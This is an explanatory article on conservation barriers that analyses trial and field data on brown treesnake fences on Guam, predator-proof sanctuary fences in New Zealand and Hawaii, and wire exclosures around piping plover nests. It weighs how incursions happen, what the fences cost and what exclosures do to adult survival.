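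The trials took place in a fenced arena in 2019 and 2020. *Arena trial breach attempts and morphometric data of brown treesnakes and rats* (Hileman, 2021) contains records of the attempts and measurements of the animals, so other researchers can check how size affected the results. The table gives the results for snakes.

| Mesh below the hood | Size of openings | Snakes | Attempts | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
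| Woven wire | 4.9 × 12 mm | 112 | at least 1,031 | 2, both by one small snake |
| Woven wire | 6 × 6 mm | 65 | 611 | 0 |
| Mini chain link | 7 × 9 mm | 97 | 1,053 | 0 |

The first mesh stopped 111 of 112 snakes (99.1%) and about 99.8% of attempts. The bulge barrier's 99% is also a per-attempt rate, so it is comparable with the mesh's second figure.

No snake climbed either woven mesh, so the small snake that breached the first one must have got past another way, perhaps by squeezing through an opening or finding a gap at an edge. Some snakes climbed the mini chain link, and shorter snakes were more likely to succeed, but none then got past the hood. The danger to the bulge barrier came from the very longest snakes. A trial that used only large snakes would therefore have tested the bulge much harder than the mesh.

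The team also tested the hood by itself, because a snake that can't climb the mesh never reaches it. They gave 39 snakes a climbable surface, and the hood stopped all 94 of their attempts to get past. It also stopped 21 rats, which made 5,079 attempts between them. The rats were much more persistent, averaging about 240 attempts each compared with fewer than three for the snakes, but the sample was still only 21 rats.

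With woven wire, the hood is a second layer. A snake must climb the mesh and then get round the hood, and none of the tested snakes managed either. Suppose that, over the years, poor work or damage lets one snake in 100 up the mesh, and that the hood fails against one in 100 of those. If the two failures are independent, one snake in 10,000 gets over. A bad seam low on this fence would let a snake climb only as far as the hood, whereas a bad seam at Area 50 could let it into the reserve.

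The multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail for different reasons. A branch resting across the top, a fallen section or an open gate lets a snake past both at once. The hood also doesn't stop a snake that goes through the mesh, which may be how the only breaches in the trials happened. Snakes small enough to climb mini chain link face only one layer, the hood.

### From the arena to the forest

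Hileman and colleagues did not test the effects of wind. They recommended that engineers next study wind loading, structural strength and how the materials interact. After a typhoon in May 2023, the charity American Humane reported that damaged conservation fences had left Guam rails exposed to predators, according to Malama (2023). The arena trials also could not show how years of salt air, rust and plant growth would affect the mesh and hood, and poor upkeep was among the suspected causes at Area 50.

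A large fence against snakes, pigs and deer already stands on Andersen Air Force Base, around 135 acres (55 hectares) that the military set aside in 2011. Landers reports that it stops snakes with a bulge, an older design that Rodda and colleagues had advised against for reserves. Every 90 days a helicopter also drops bait laced with Tylenol, a painkiller that is poisonous to the snakes. The programme dropped 46,200 baits in five years, and staff say that snakes have become harder to find inside the fence. Because the fence and the bait are used together, the decline doesn't show how many snakes the fence keeps out.

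A fence closer to the one in the arena trials has at least been planned. Pacific Island Times' *Navy proposes invasive species barrier project at Marine Corps Camp Blaz* (2021) reported that in October 2021 the Navy proposed a barrier against treesnakes, rats, cats, pigs and deer at Camp Blaz, a Marine Corps base on Guam. By early 2023 the planned fence was 3,790 m long and 2.1 m high with a hood on top, according to NAVFAC Pacific's *Project Labor Agreement Inquiry for FY23 P-187 Brown Tree Snake Exclusion Barrier*, a notice from the Navy's construction command. The notice put the project's cost at between $25 million and $100 million and the building time at 450 days. Even the lower figure is about $6,600 per metre of fence, though it also covers access paths and an irrigation pipeline. The Navy does not appear to have announced that the fence is finished, and there seem to be no field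 results for a hooded barrier on Guam since the arena trials.

The plan specifies stainless steel for the mesh, posts and hood, which should reduce the rusting seen at Area 50. But the mesh is chain link, and if it resembles the mini chain link from the arena, small snakes will be able to climb it and only the hood will stop them. The fence will also have gates for vehicles and pedestrians, because staff need to get in to plant trees and monitor the forest. How well the fence keeps snakes out will depend partly on those gates and on whether the Navy fits the deflectors that Area 50 lacked.

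## Predator-proof fences in New Zealand and Hawaii

Fences similar to the hooded one planned for Guam already stand in New Zealand and Hawaii. Zealandia, New Zealand's oldest large sanctuary with such a fence, dates from 1999, and Hawaii got its first fence of this kind in 2011. The builders wanted to stop every introduced mammal, from mice to deer.

Managers have since recorded hundreds of incursions, but none has been traced to a new way past an intact fence. The usual explanations are fallen trees, rust, jammed water gates, gates left open, and fences that end at the sea. The records are good evidence about these ordinary faults, but they are weak evidence about new behaviour because hardly anyone has seen an animal come in.

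### A fence sized by trials

The 2 m fence that Day and MacGibbon tested has four main parts, each designed to counter a behaviour they had measured in captive animals.

| Part | Size | Behaviour it answers | Result in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Openings at most 6 mm wide in one direction | Squeezing (mice) | No mouse got through a hole narrower than 7.1 mm |
| Buried skirt | At least 300 mm out from the base | Digging (rabbits, hares, Norway rats, stoats) | No animal began a hole more than 250 mm from the fence |
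| Height | 2 m | Jumping (cats) | Cats jumped up to 1.8 m |
| Hood | Juts out 330 mm | Climbing (cats, possums, rats, stoats, mice) | Cats reached furthest round it but could not grip the smooth steel |

The mesh has to be very fine only because of mice. The team bred wild mice in cages and gave them up to a day to get through a mesh partition to food, water and shelter. All the juveniles and 71% of the adults got through square holes 10 mm wide, and one juvenile in 24 got through 8 mm holes. Young house shrews also got through the 10 mm mesh, but 13 mm mesh kept out every other species, so a flaw 10 mm wide lets in little besides mice.

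The skirt lies flat because rabbits can fairly easily dig under a metre of mesh buried upright. Corners need extra care because the animals made more than 75% of their escape attempts there. They tended to run along the base of the fence and try to escape only where the fence changed direction.

The animals also surprised the designers. Stoats jumped across a band of smooth steel 600 mm wide, so the team added a rolled cap on top. Two large tomcats climbed over a 900 mm section of loose netting, and the netting on the later design was 1.5 to 2 m high. The fence needed a longer hood to stop macaques in Mauritius, and a skirt fixed to the rock with a cement mix to stop mice on Hawaiian lava. By the time the team designed the 2 m fence, they knew of escape methods that nobody could have listed at the start. The trials documented these methods before a sanctuary depended on the fence, which may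 be one reason the field records contain so little undocumented behaviour.

With these changes, the 2 m fence held every animal in the trials, including 167 mice, 87 ship rats (climbing rats also called black rats), 58 cats and 42 possums. The lack of escapes is stronger evidence for species tested in larger numbers. If 3.4% of ship rats could escape, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the 87 would do so, so the true share is probably lower. With only two stoats tested, the share able to escape would have to be 78% for the chance of seeing no escapes to be that low, so the field records for stoats matter much more than the trial.

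### What electric fences missed

Day and MacGibbon designed their physical barriers after an electric fence failed to stop most of the climbers. Cats, possums and stoats crossed it, and five of 13 mice slipped through a 20 mm gap between the mesh and the nearest live wire. Three of five ship rats got under, through or round the wires. Shocks knocked rats to the ground but did not stop the persistent ones. Possums and cats could also jump from the ground to the top of the upper set of wires.

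Another weakness of electric fences is that, unlike steel hoods, they need power. Day and MacGibbon cite two earlier studies in which possums quickly crossed electric fences when the power failed.

Most of these animals escaped by climbing, jumping or squeezing through, which are familiar behaviours that the fence was not built to stop. The behaviour of the stoats that ran through the wires between pulses is more likely to have been undocumented. The earliest record of it that Day and MacGibbon cite is their own unpublished report of 2002, so anyone who put up an electric fence against stoats before then probably had no way of knowing that stoats could do this.

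### What let the animals in

Three collections of field records cover most of the known incursions. Day and MacGibbon followed 18 sites that used their company's fences. *How pest-fenced ecosanctuaries and Predator Free 2050 can work together better* (Innes 2024), a report for New Zealand's Department of Conservation, gives later counts from several sanctuaries. *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* (Young and VanderWerf 2024) describes 12 completed fences.

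The table sorts the main cases by the five causes of failure.

| Site | Incursions | Reported or suspected route | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the 18 early sites | Mice, rats, possums, stoat, cat | Open gates, erosion, fallen trees, an object left beside the fence | Defect |
| Tawharanui, 2005–2010 | 75, mainly cats and ship rats | Probably round the open ends | Known behaviour beyond the design limit |
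| Maungatautari, 2008–2018 | 106 animals trapped | Not given; fallen trees open the fence most often | Probably defects |
| Orokonui, 2015 | At least four stoats | Water gate, or frozen snow on the hood | Probably defects |
| Zealandia | Mice | Mesh openings wider than 6 mm | Defect |
| Honouliuli, Oʻahu | 21 to 88 mongooses a year, then none | Corroded skirt | Defect |
| James Campbell refuge, Oʻahu | 3.75 rats a year; two mongooses | Corroded skirt; tunnels under it | Defect; known behaviour beyond the design limit |
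| Kahuamaʻa, Kauaʻi | 1.5 rats a year | Gaps where pigs had rooted | Defect |
| Kaʻena Point, Oʻahu | A rat every 56 days; some cats and mongooses | Open ends; an old culvert | Known behaviour beyond the design limit; defect |

A fallen tree counts as a defect because it leaves the fence different from its plan. An open end is part of the plan, so it does not count as one. The designers accepted that cats could walk around it along the beach.

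Nine of the 18 early sites had incursions. Two of the nine had fences with open ends, and Day and MacGibbon attribute the incursions at the other seven to ordinary defects. Eight of the ten fences longer than 1 km had at least one incursion, compared with one of the eight shorter fences.

Relative to their length, the fences at Maungatautari and Rotokare have performed about equally well against ship rats. Maungatautari, a forested mountain in the Waikato, has a 47 km fence, and staff trapped 80 ship rats inside it from 2008 to 2018, along with 16 weasels, six hedgehogs, two stoats, a cat and a possum. Innes calculates the rate for ship rats as one a year for every 7 km of fence. Rotokare, a sanctuary in Taranaki with about 8.4 km of fence, has had only 16 ship rats since 2009, or roughly one a year for every 8 km.

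Adjusting for fence length also makes Hawaii's best result less impressive. Young and VanderWerf cite Nihoku on Kauaʻi, where one rat got in over seven years, as proof that a fence made entirely of stainless steel can keep rodents out. But the Nihoku fence is only 617 m long, and at Maungatautari's rate per kilometre, a fence of that length would let in 0.6 rats in seven years. The 1.1 km fence at the James Campbell refuge has let in 3.75 rats a year, more than 20 times Maungatautari's rate per kilometre. Upkeep may explain part of this difference, because Maungatautari has alarms and staff on call, while the Hawaiian managers mostly inspected their fences four times a year or when they had the chance. The number of rats living outside each fence and how well staff trap inside it must also affect the figures.

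### Beaches, rust and pigs

At Tawharanui, a park north of Auckland, a 2.7 km fence crosses a peninsula from coast to coast. At low tide, up to 60 m of beach lies open beyond each end. According to Innes, the 75 incursions between 2005 and 2010 involved 83 animals. Cats made more than 50 of the incursions, possibly the same few cats coming and going. Most of the 83 animals were ship rats, but some of these were born inside the fence after a few founders bred there in 2007 and 2008.

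Nobody proved which route the animals at Tawharanui used. The open ends of the fence are the most likely, but animals could also have swum ashore or come in with traffic, either by slipping through the automatic vehicle gate or in the luggage of some of the park's 160,000 visitors a year.

Stoats have also bred behind a fence. Local Matters' *Worst fears realised at sanctuary* describes an open sanctuary near Auckland where five stoats and a weasel got in, one at a time, over about ten years. Staff removed them all before any gave birth. Then they caught two juvenile stoats and thought that up to seven more might still be at large, which shows that one missed female could account for a whole group of incursions.

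Soil conditions caused much of the fence damage in Hawaii. Part of the Honouliuli fence stands in salty silt, which turned into airless mud when it flooded. Bacteria in the mud produced hydrogen sulfide, which became sulfuric acid at the surface and ate through the stainless steel skirt within a year. Mongooses got in every 4 to 17 days until managers replaced the damaged skirt, and then the incursions stopped. This is the best evidence in these records that a suspected cause was the real one, because the repair removed the fault but left the mongooses free to try other ways in.

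At Kahuamaʻa, pigs rooted along the edge of the skirt and left gaps that rats and mice could use. The trials had shown that the fence stopped both pigs and rats, but they could not have revealed that pigs could make gaps for rats without crossing the fence themselves.

The James Campbell refuge is the closest case to new behaviour. Rodents there sometimes tunnelled under the skirt in sandy soil, although no animal in the trials had dug under a skirt unaided. Managers widened the skirt from about 30 cm to 80 cm and deepened it from 10 cm to between 30 and 40 cm. Day and MacGibbon had already seen rats get under a skirt with the help of a log, so this was known behaviour that exceeded the design limit. The case also supports the suspicion about parts that rely on an animal's habits, because animals in the pens dug close to the fence but rodents in the Hawaiian sand did not always do so.

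Kaʻena Point had a culvert from the 1940s that everyone thought was blocked. Footprint-tracking cards showed a cluster of rodent activity around it, and closer inspection revealed an opening. Young and VanderWerf report maintenance problems at 11 of the 12 fences, most of them within a year of completion. The skirt needed work at six of the 11 and the hood at four. Galvanised steel on the windward side of one fence failed completely within two years, though the site was almost a kilometre from the sea.

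### The stoats of Orokonui

The most damaging incursion was at Orokonui, a 307-hectare sanctuary near Dunedin with an 8.7 km fence. Elton Smith recalls in *Fine line between sanctuary and slaughter* that when the fence closed in 2007, his team naively assumed that removing the animals inside would be enough. According to Innes, by 2024 the sanctuary had recorded seven incursions by ship rats, three by stoats, and one each by a weasel, a hedgehog and a rabbit.

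Stoats first entered the sanctuary in 2010. As Smith recounts in *The tale of a stoat*, staff quickly trapped two males, which seemed to have done very little harm. In 2015 at least four stoats got in. The sanctuary then had about 46 tīeke, or South Island saddlebacks, a native bird that cannot live alongside stoats. All the tīeke disappeared within a few months.

Staff trapped two stoats in January 2015 and a third in November. DNA tests indicated that the first two were siblings and that the third, a female, was unrelated to them, so there had probably been two incursions. In January 2016, Scoop published the sanctuary's explanation that one group may have come through the water gates, which open when a stream runs high, and the other may have climbed over in June, when snow froze on the hood. Smith later wrote that the snow slipped down and formed kilometres of ice bridge.

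The dates make the water gates a more likely way in than the snow. The siblings were caught five months before the snow fell. Smith also recalls that one stoat lived in the sanctuary for about ten months. If this was the female caught in November, she had arrived by about January, also before the snow. Chamberlain reported in *Stoats caught in ecosanctuary* that Smith then considered a jammed water gate the likelier route. But there was at least one more stoat, and it could have crossed the ice.

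Neither route required a stoat to do anything new. Sticks and stones can hold a water gate open after a flood has gone, which is a maintenance failure. If a stoat swam through while the gate was open for the stream, that was passage with traffic, in this case water. The ice bridge does seem to have surprised the team. Stoats were known to climb well, and rough ice on the hood covers the smooth surface that the design depends on. The designers did not know what snow would do to the fence, and a complete list of what animals can do would not have included that.

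Orokonui has since repaired the fence to cope better with extreme weather. It has also reduced the number of stoats that reach the fence. A project called Halo traps stoats and possums over thousands of hectares around the sanctuary, and a trap line just outside the fence now catches a couple of stoats a year, down from more than 20. If each stoat is as likely to get in as before, this drop should cut expected breaches by about 90%, whatever route the stoats use. But ship rats are increasing, as Smith expected with fewer stoats around.

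### Would anyone notice a new way over?

Day and MacGibbon report that whenever an animal was detected inside the fence at any of their 18 sites, a known fault could have let it in. They take this as evidence that animals do not get past an intact fence.

Attributing an incursion to a recent fault is most reliable where faults are rare. If a fence has been sound for two years and a rat appears the morning after a tree falls on it, the rat very probably got in because of the tree. At Maungatautari, however, there is nearly always a recent fault somewhere. Staff answered 110 alarms in 2022/23. Cambridge News' *Under pressure* (2026) reports that the fence was opened up 22 times in 12 months, a record for the sanctuary, and that falling trees caused 95% of these openings. Staff could therefore easily record a rat that had found a new way over the hood as one that had used a fallen tree.

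The 95% also refers to holes in the fence, not to the share of animals that came in because of trees. For 2022/23, Innes reports 17 breaches by mammals and 22 incursions. The totals alone don't show whether several animals came through one hole or some came in by an unknown route.

An experiment at Maungatautari suggests that many breaches leave no trace. *Behaviour of invader ship rats behind fences at Maungatautari* reports that in 2006 Innes, Watts and colleagues caught six adult male ship rats near the fence, fitted them with radio transmitters and released them one at a time just inside it. Four went back over the fence to their old ranges, two of them within a day. Only three of the six left footprints in the tracking tunnels inside.

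The hood faces outwards, so it does much less to stop an animal leaving. Cats climbed out of nine of the 11 fenced sites in Hawaii, so managers did not have to trap them. If two-thirds of invading rats also leave on their own, the 80 rats that staff trapped at Maungatautari would mean that about 240 got in. The two-thirds figure comes from only six males that lived next to the fenced area, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Still, the number trapped is clearly a minimum for the number that got in.

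Some evidence, however, suggests that animals got in through holes rather than by finding new ways past the fences. If mongooses had an unknown way past the Honouliuli fence, some should have kept arriving after the repair. At Maungatautari's early fences, Day and MacGibbon counted 12 serious faults in three years, ten of them caused by falling trees. Rodents got in after three of the 12, and in all three cases the damage had gone unrepaired for at least six hours.

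So undocumented behaviour is probably not a common way past these fences, but nobody can give a figure for it. The released rats that did not leave at once stayed close to the release point for about three days, so a rat trapped soon after it got in should still be near where it entered. Staff could publish the distance from each early capture to the nearest known damage. Captures far from any would show where to put a camera.

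### Why mice are a separate problem

Mice have returned to, or never left, most of the places where managers tried to get rid of them. They returned to Orokonui within a year of the fence closing, which Smith partly blames on early design flaws. Day and MacGibbon report that some openings in Zealandia's woven mesh were 6 mm or wider. In Hawaii, Young and VanderWerf found mouse incursions at every site but could not calculate a rate because mice were present almost continuously. At some sites they could not tell whether the mice had ever left.

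A mouse found inside a fence may never have crossed it, as with the snakes at Area 50 on Guam. Mice breed so fast that whether the first ones crossed the fence or were already inside soon makes no difference to the manager. Counting mice with the rats and stoats would make the fences look far worse without showing that any mice had crossed them.

Mice have been abundant at Maungatautari since 2011, when managers concluded that they could no longer afford to keep finding and removing them all. Two smaller enclosures within the sanctuary, of 35 and 65 hectares, have their own fences. These have stayed largely free of mice since 2005 and 2006, apart from some short-lived incursions, even though mice live all along the other side of the mesh. A well-kept fence can evidently hold mice back for years. Rotokare has done the same over a larger area by removing every group of mice that got in.

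### A runway for rats

The outer edge of the older hood design curls into a gutter, and ship rats run along it. The trials did not reveal this. In the summer of 2015–16, cameras along Maungatautari's outer fence recorded rats in the hood 42 times over 131 nights of sampling, and mice four times. Tracking tunnels at the foot of the fence recorded no rats. The gutter hides rats from the cats that patrol below, and it is full of wētā, large native insects that rats eat.

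Researchers put lamps in the fence's hood to scare the rats off, but the rats ignored them. Habitat mattered more, with cameras recording 29 visits at sites facing forest and 13 at sites facing pasture, although the researchers had moved some cameras to the forest partway through. Keeping a strip of open ground beside the fence might therefore reduce visits.

None of these rats had breached the fence. The hood still stopped them from reaching the top, but it kept them within a few centimetres of it, at the height where falling branches do their damage. The gutter doesn't make an intact fence easier to breach, but it shortens the time before a rat meets a new gap. The rats were using the fence in a way nobody had planned for, and this made its ordinary defects more dangerous.

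Builders in Hawaii have since dropped the gutter. Their newer hood slopes up and then down, with no curl at the edge. Young and VanderWerf say it costs less to make, adds a little height and doesn't collect the water that sped up corrosion in the older design. Fifteen of the 18 fences built or planned in Hawaii use it. The review does not compare rat incursions under the two hoods, and the fences differ in too many other ways to isolate the hood's effect from the existing figures.

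### Are leaky fences worth the money?

In *Are predator-proof fences the answer to New Zealand’s terrestrial faunal biodiversity crisis?*, Scofield, Cullen and Wang (2011) argued that many fenced sanctuaries were expensive zoos surrounded by degraded habitat. They estimated that 18 projects had spent more than NZ$24 million on fences around 7,133 hectares, or about $3,365 per hectare. They concluded that fences cost ten to a hundred times as much as trapping and poisoning in unfenced reserves, which cost between $11 and $155 per hectare a year.

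That comparison is between a one-off cost and a yearly one. Scofield and his co-authors assume that a fence lasts 25 years, so the $3,365 comes to about $135 a year. Their figure for maintenance adds about $27. The total of $162 is slightly above the cost of the most expensive unfenced work and about 15 times that of the cheapest. This total is too low, because it omits interest, repair labour and the cost of removing the animals inside. Fences do seem more expensive, but by much less than the article claims.

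Innes, Lee and colleagues (2012) agreed in their reply, *Role of predator-proof fences in restoring New Zealand's biodiversity*, that fences are expensive, and called them "pest-resistant rather than pest-proof". But they objected that fenced and unfenced reserves achieve different results. Unfenced reserves always have some predators, and attempts to bring saddlebacks and hihi, another native bird, back to such reserves had failed, at least partly because of predation.

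They also described stoats as very rare invaders, and wrote that they knew of no possum, hedgehog, rabbit, ferret or Norway rat that had got back into any sanctuary with a complete fence, except where people had let it in. The second claim was too generous, because Day and MacGibbon had already listed possums inside two small fenced sites, and the later counts include a possum and six hedgehogs at Maungatautari. The claim about stoats has held up better, with two trapped at Maungatautari in about a decade.

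Scofield and Cullen (2012) responded in *Fenced sanctuaries need critical evaluation* that the reply had not refuted their main points, which were that nobody had properly assessed what the fences cost or whether they helped species, and that cheaper methods existed.

Evidence on the benefits has improved since then, at least in Hawaii. Young and VanderWerf report that wedge-tailed shearwaters at Kaʻena Point raised 0.29 young per nesting attempt before the fence and 0.50 after it. At Honouliuli, 83% of Hawaiian stilt eggs hatched, compared with 35% at a nearby wetland that had trapping but no fence. Other differences between the years or between the two sites may have contributed, but the gains are large.

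How many predator incursions a sanctuary can tolerate depends on which species live there. The shearwaters at Kaʻena Point did better behind a fence even though it lets in a rat every eight weeks. Orokonui recorded three stoat incursions in 17 years, but one bad year was enough to wipe out its saddlebacks.

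## Wire cages around piping plover nests

The piping plover is a small North American shorebird that lays its eggs in a shallow scrape on open beaches. Since the late 1980s, managers have covered many of its nests with exclosures, wire cages whose mesh lets the parents through but keeps larger animals out. Unlike the stoats at Orokonui, which had to get inside the fence to do any harm, birds of prey have killed parents near some of the cages without entering them. The cages protect the eggs, as intended, but the population loses adults instead.

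### The first cages

*Use of Predator Exclosures to Protect Piping Plover Nests* (Rimmer and Deblinger, 1990) describes trials at Crane Beach in Massachusetts, where foxes, crows and skunks were eating most of the eggs. Each exclosure was a triangle of wire mesh with a perimeter of 30.5 m, which put the nest about 2.9 m from the nearest side. The mesh had 5 cm openings and ran 20 to 25 cm into the sand to stop burrowing. Rows of black twine across the top kept birds out, and the posts were shorter than the mesh so that gulls and crows could not perch on them. Each exclosure cost about $50.

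From 1986 to 1989, 24 of 26 caged nests hatched (92%), compared with six of 24 uncaged nests (25%). Rimmer and Deblinger acknowledge that they did not assign the cages at random. They caged no nests in 1986 and tried to cage every nest in 1988 and 1989, so the uncaged group included some nests that predators had destroyed before anyone could protect them. But of the 17 nests deliberately left uncaged, only five hatched (29%), so this bias is too small to explain the gap.

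The cages had to keep predators out, let adults and chicks pass freely, and allow the plovers to breed as normal. None of these requirements covered the parents' safety from a predator outside the cage. A few observations hinted at trouble. An owl left tracks inside one cage, though the eggs and both parents were unharmed the next day, and a gull perched on another cage three times in one day. Earlier researchers who had caged the nests of killdeer, a related species, thought the cages attracted predators. Rimmer and Deblinger saw no sign of this and recommended their design to other managers.

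Cages spread quickly, and by 1993 managers were using them in every state and at least three Canadian provinces within the plover's Atlantic breeding range (Cohen, Hecht and colleagues, 2016, *To exclose nests or not*).

### Merlins in Alberta

Managers in Alberta used smaller cages, about 1.2 m across, which they called medium-sized. Engley and Prescott report in *Exclosures to Protect Piping Plover Nests in Alberta, 1998-2001* that predators took four adult plovers at these cages in three years before 1999. In 1999, staff recorded 26 incidents of raptors preying on adults at the cages. Schmelzeisen, Prescott and Engley (2004) report in *Methods for Controlling Depredation on Piping Plovers in Alberta* that merlins, which are small falcons, killed 23 adults that year. This was a heavy loss for one season, since a 2001 survey found only 150 piping plovers in the province.

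Having more cages doesn't seem to explain the jump. Richardson's *Use of Predator Exclosures to Protect Piping Plover Nests in Alberta and Saskatchewan 1998* reports that 28 of 40 caged nests hatched that year. Adult predation and cattle damage together caused five of the 12 failures (42%), so predators killed parents at no more than one in eight caged nests, compared with about one in three at one site in 1999.

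Engley and Prescott found that nests in medium cages had a success rate of 24.7%, almost the same as the 24.5% for uncaged nests. They calculated these rates with the Mayfield method, which uses the number of days each nest was under observation, because nests that fail early often disappear before anyone finds them. Egg predators caused most failures at uncaged nests, while the main cause of failure at caged nests was the death of a parent.

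In 2000, Alberta switched to cages 3 m across, which reduced the killing but didn't end it. The next year staff also tried cages 60 cm across and 40 cm high. The Atlantic recovery team had advised against small cages in 1996, warning that a startled plover might hit the wall and that predators could more easily find what was inside. Neither problem appeared in Alberta. Engley recorded no sign of adult predation that season at cages of either size (*Use of Predator Exclosures to Protect Piping Plover Nests in Alberta and Saskatchewan 2001*).

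One dry year with 32 nests is weak evidence, but the small cages continued to do well for most of a decade. Peters, Engley and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness and cost efficiency of different predator exclosure designs*, found that from 2002 to 2010 a nest in a small cage had a 99.4% chance of surviving each day, compared with 98.4% for an uncaged nest. Over the 34 days a plover needs to lay and incubate its eggs, this gives a caged nest about an 82% chance of surviving and an uncaged nest about 58%. Caged nests also produced about twice as many fledglings, with an average of 1.17 per nest compared with 0.59.

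The middle-sized cages were the worst, so safety evidently doesn't increase steadily with size. Schmelzeisen and colleagues suggest that the smallest cages are less conspicuous, which is plausible. But there was no randomised comparison of the three sizes in Alberta, and the number of merlins hunting around the lakes may have changed between years.

### Cage design and tree cover

*Predation on Adult Piping Plovers at Predator Exclosure Cages* (Murphy, Michaud and colleagues, 2003) combined records from Alberta, Saskatchewan, North Dakota and Montana for 1993 to 2002. Predators killed adults near 68 of 1,355 caged nests (5%), compared with no detected deaths at 420 uncaged nests. Raptors accounted for 78% of the losses. The risk varied greatly with the type of cage and the number of trees within 2 km. Murphy and colleagues class cages of 1 to 1.7 m as small, a category that includes Alberta's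 medium size.

| Cage | Trees within 2 km | Adult predation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1.7 m across, wire mesh top | 4% (low) or 15% (moderate) cover | Up to 48% of applications |
| 3–4 m across, soft netting top | Low cover | 0.7% of applications a year |
| 1–1.7 m across | Almost none (North Dakota–Montana border) | None in 393 applications |
| No cage | Various | None detected at 420 nests |

The 5% average is a poor guide to any particular beach. A manager on the treeless border could have used small cages for years without losing an adult, then recommended them in good faith to someone whose lake had trees. Trees presumably give raptors somewhere to nest and watch from. Schmelzeisen and colleagues recommend removing old stick nests around the main plover lakes, which should leave raptors fewer places to breed.

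The large, soft-topped cages may be almost as safe as no cage in areas with few trees. Murphy and colleagues counted deaths at 0.7% of 303 such nests, or about two. No deaths were found at 420 uncaged nests, but the true rate there could still be as high as 0.7%, and a dead bird is probably harder to find where no cage marks the nest. Large cages didn't solve the problem everywhere. At one site, predators killed adults at 34% of 55 nests with small cages, and still did so at 11% of 39 nests after large cages replaced them following the 1999 season. Some of that drop may reflect a change in the local raptors.

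### A rare event that became common

When Rimmer and Deblinger designed their cages, falcons were well known to hunt small birds, and there was a published suggestion that cages attracted predators. But there was apparently no record of a raptor killing a parent bird beside a cage, so for them the behaviour was probably undocumented. By 1999 the Alberta managers had records of four deaths, and Richardson had reported predation on adults from the season before. For the managers, the behaviour was documented but had been rare, and it suddenly became common.

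After four deaths in three years, most people would have expected one or two more. The managers may have been wrong to treat the low death rate as a fixed property of the cage, because it also depended on which predators were nearby.

Managers may also have recorded some adult deaths as abandoned nests, because they usually classify a nest as abandoned when the clutch goes cold inside an intact cage. Vaske, Rimmer and Deblinger found that plovers had abandoned only 22 of 211 caged nests (10%), which seems a small loss if the parents are alive and can lay again. But according to Cohen and colleagues, a 2010 study of Great Lakes plovers produced evidence that apparent abandonment often means a parent has died. A parent may therefore have died at some of the 22 nests.

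Other long-term studies also found that exclosures can increase adult mortality. *Predator Exclosures Enhance Reproductive Success but Increase Adult Mortality of Piping Plovers* (Barber, Nowak and colleagues, 2010) drew on 22 years of data from Prince Edward Island. *Effect of Mammalian Predator Management on Snowy Plover Breeding Success* (Neuman, Page and colleagues, 2004) reported higher mortality among snowy plovers incubating inside exclosures and no increase in the number of breeding adults.

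### Three later studies

More recent findings differ on whether cages still lead to adult deaths. The most reassuring evidence comes from an experiment on the northern Great Plains from 2014 to 2016, reported in *Experimental evaluation of predator exclosures on nest, chick, and adult survival* (2022). Anteau, Swift and colleagues followed 418 nests, 453 chicks and 367 adults, caging half the nests at some wetlands and none at others.

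Caged nests had a 73% chance of surviving, compared with 58% for uncaged nests at the same wetlands and 52% for nests at wetlands without cages. Among chicks from caged nests, 51% survived to fledge, compared with 34% from uncaged nests at the same wetlands and 37% at wetlands without cages. Multiplying the nest and chick survival rates gives each egg in a caged nest roughly a 37% chance of producing a fledgling, about twice the 19% at wetlands without cages. This calculation ignores eggs that fail in an otherwise successful nest.

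Adults survived incubation at almost the same rate whether their own nest had a cage (90%) or was an uncaged nest at a wetland with cages (89%). Only 75% survived at wetlands without any cages. We can't attribute all of that difference to the cages, because uncaged birds near them survived about as well and the wetlands may have differed in their predators. Still, the experiment found no evidence that cages were killing adults, and annual survival did not differ with caging either.

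A seven-year study of plovers in New Jersey, *Predator exclosures increase nest success but reduce adult survival* (Stantial, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. Cages raised nest success by 62%, but birds were 4.7 times as likely to abandon a caged nest as an uncaged one, probably because one of the pair had died. Adults from abandoned nests were less likely to survive, especially males. Females that abandoned a first nest also moved ten times as far before nesting again as those that lost one to other causes, so a beach can lose both members of a pair when a predator kills one.

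*Effects of nest exclosure on nest and adult survival of piping plover* (Forsberg, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined 340 nests and 71 adults on sandpits away from the river in Nebraska. It found weak evidence that cages slightly improved nest survival and no evidence that they affected adult survival. With so few adults, moderate harm to them could easily go undetected. An estimated 51% of adults survived the breeding period (interval 33% to 69%), but the method cannot distinguish birds that died from birds that left.

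Sometimes a cage fails to protect even the eggs. Mabee and Estelle (2000), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Predator Exclosures for Plovers*, found no significant difference in survival between caged and uncaged nests in Colorado. Schmelzeisen and colleagues report a suggestion that Colorado had more small mammals and reptiles that prey on nests. A mesh that lets a plover through also lets smaller animals through, so these predators could have entered by the same openings as the birds.

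### When saved eggs repay lost adults

These results can all be right, because the value of a cage depends on how many eggs predators would have taken without it and how many adults die with it. Cohen and colleagues built a population model to weigh the two. If every female breeds from her first year, which is a simplification, their model reduces to one line:

λ = (1 − D) × (0.74 + 0.39H)

Here λ is the number of females next year for each female this year, so the population grows when λ is above 1. H is the share of females that hatch a nest during the season, and D is the extra share that die because of the cages. The annual survival rate of adults is 0.74. The value 0.39 comes from multiplying the 1.88 female chicks in an average successful nest by the 40% that fledge and the 52% of fledglings that survive to the next season.

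An adult plover has a 74% chance of surviving to the next year, compared with about 21% for a newly hatched chick. Losing one adult female harms the population about as much as losing three or four female chicks.

Plovers can also replace lost eggs. Suppose 70% of the birds that lose a nest try again, up to three attempts in all. If a share h of nests hatch, the share of birds that hatch a nest within three attempts is H = h + 0.7(1 − h)h + 0.49(1 − h)²h. The table uses these formulas to find the largest increase in the female death rate that the additional chicks can offset. The first row uses the averages from Cohen and colleagues' 28 Atlantic sites, the second describes an invented beach with few egg predators, and the third uses Alberta's nest success with the Atlantic survival rates.

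| Beach | Nests that hatch, without and with cages | Females that hatch a nest, without and with cages | Largest D that the chicks repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Atlantic site | 37%, 76% | 60%, 91% | 11% |
| Beach with few egg predators | 70%, 80% | 88%, 93% | 2% |
| Alberta, medium cages | 24.5%, 24.7% | About 44% either way | Almost zero |

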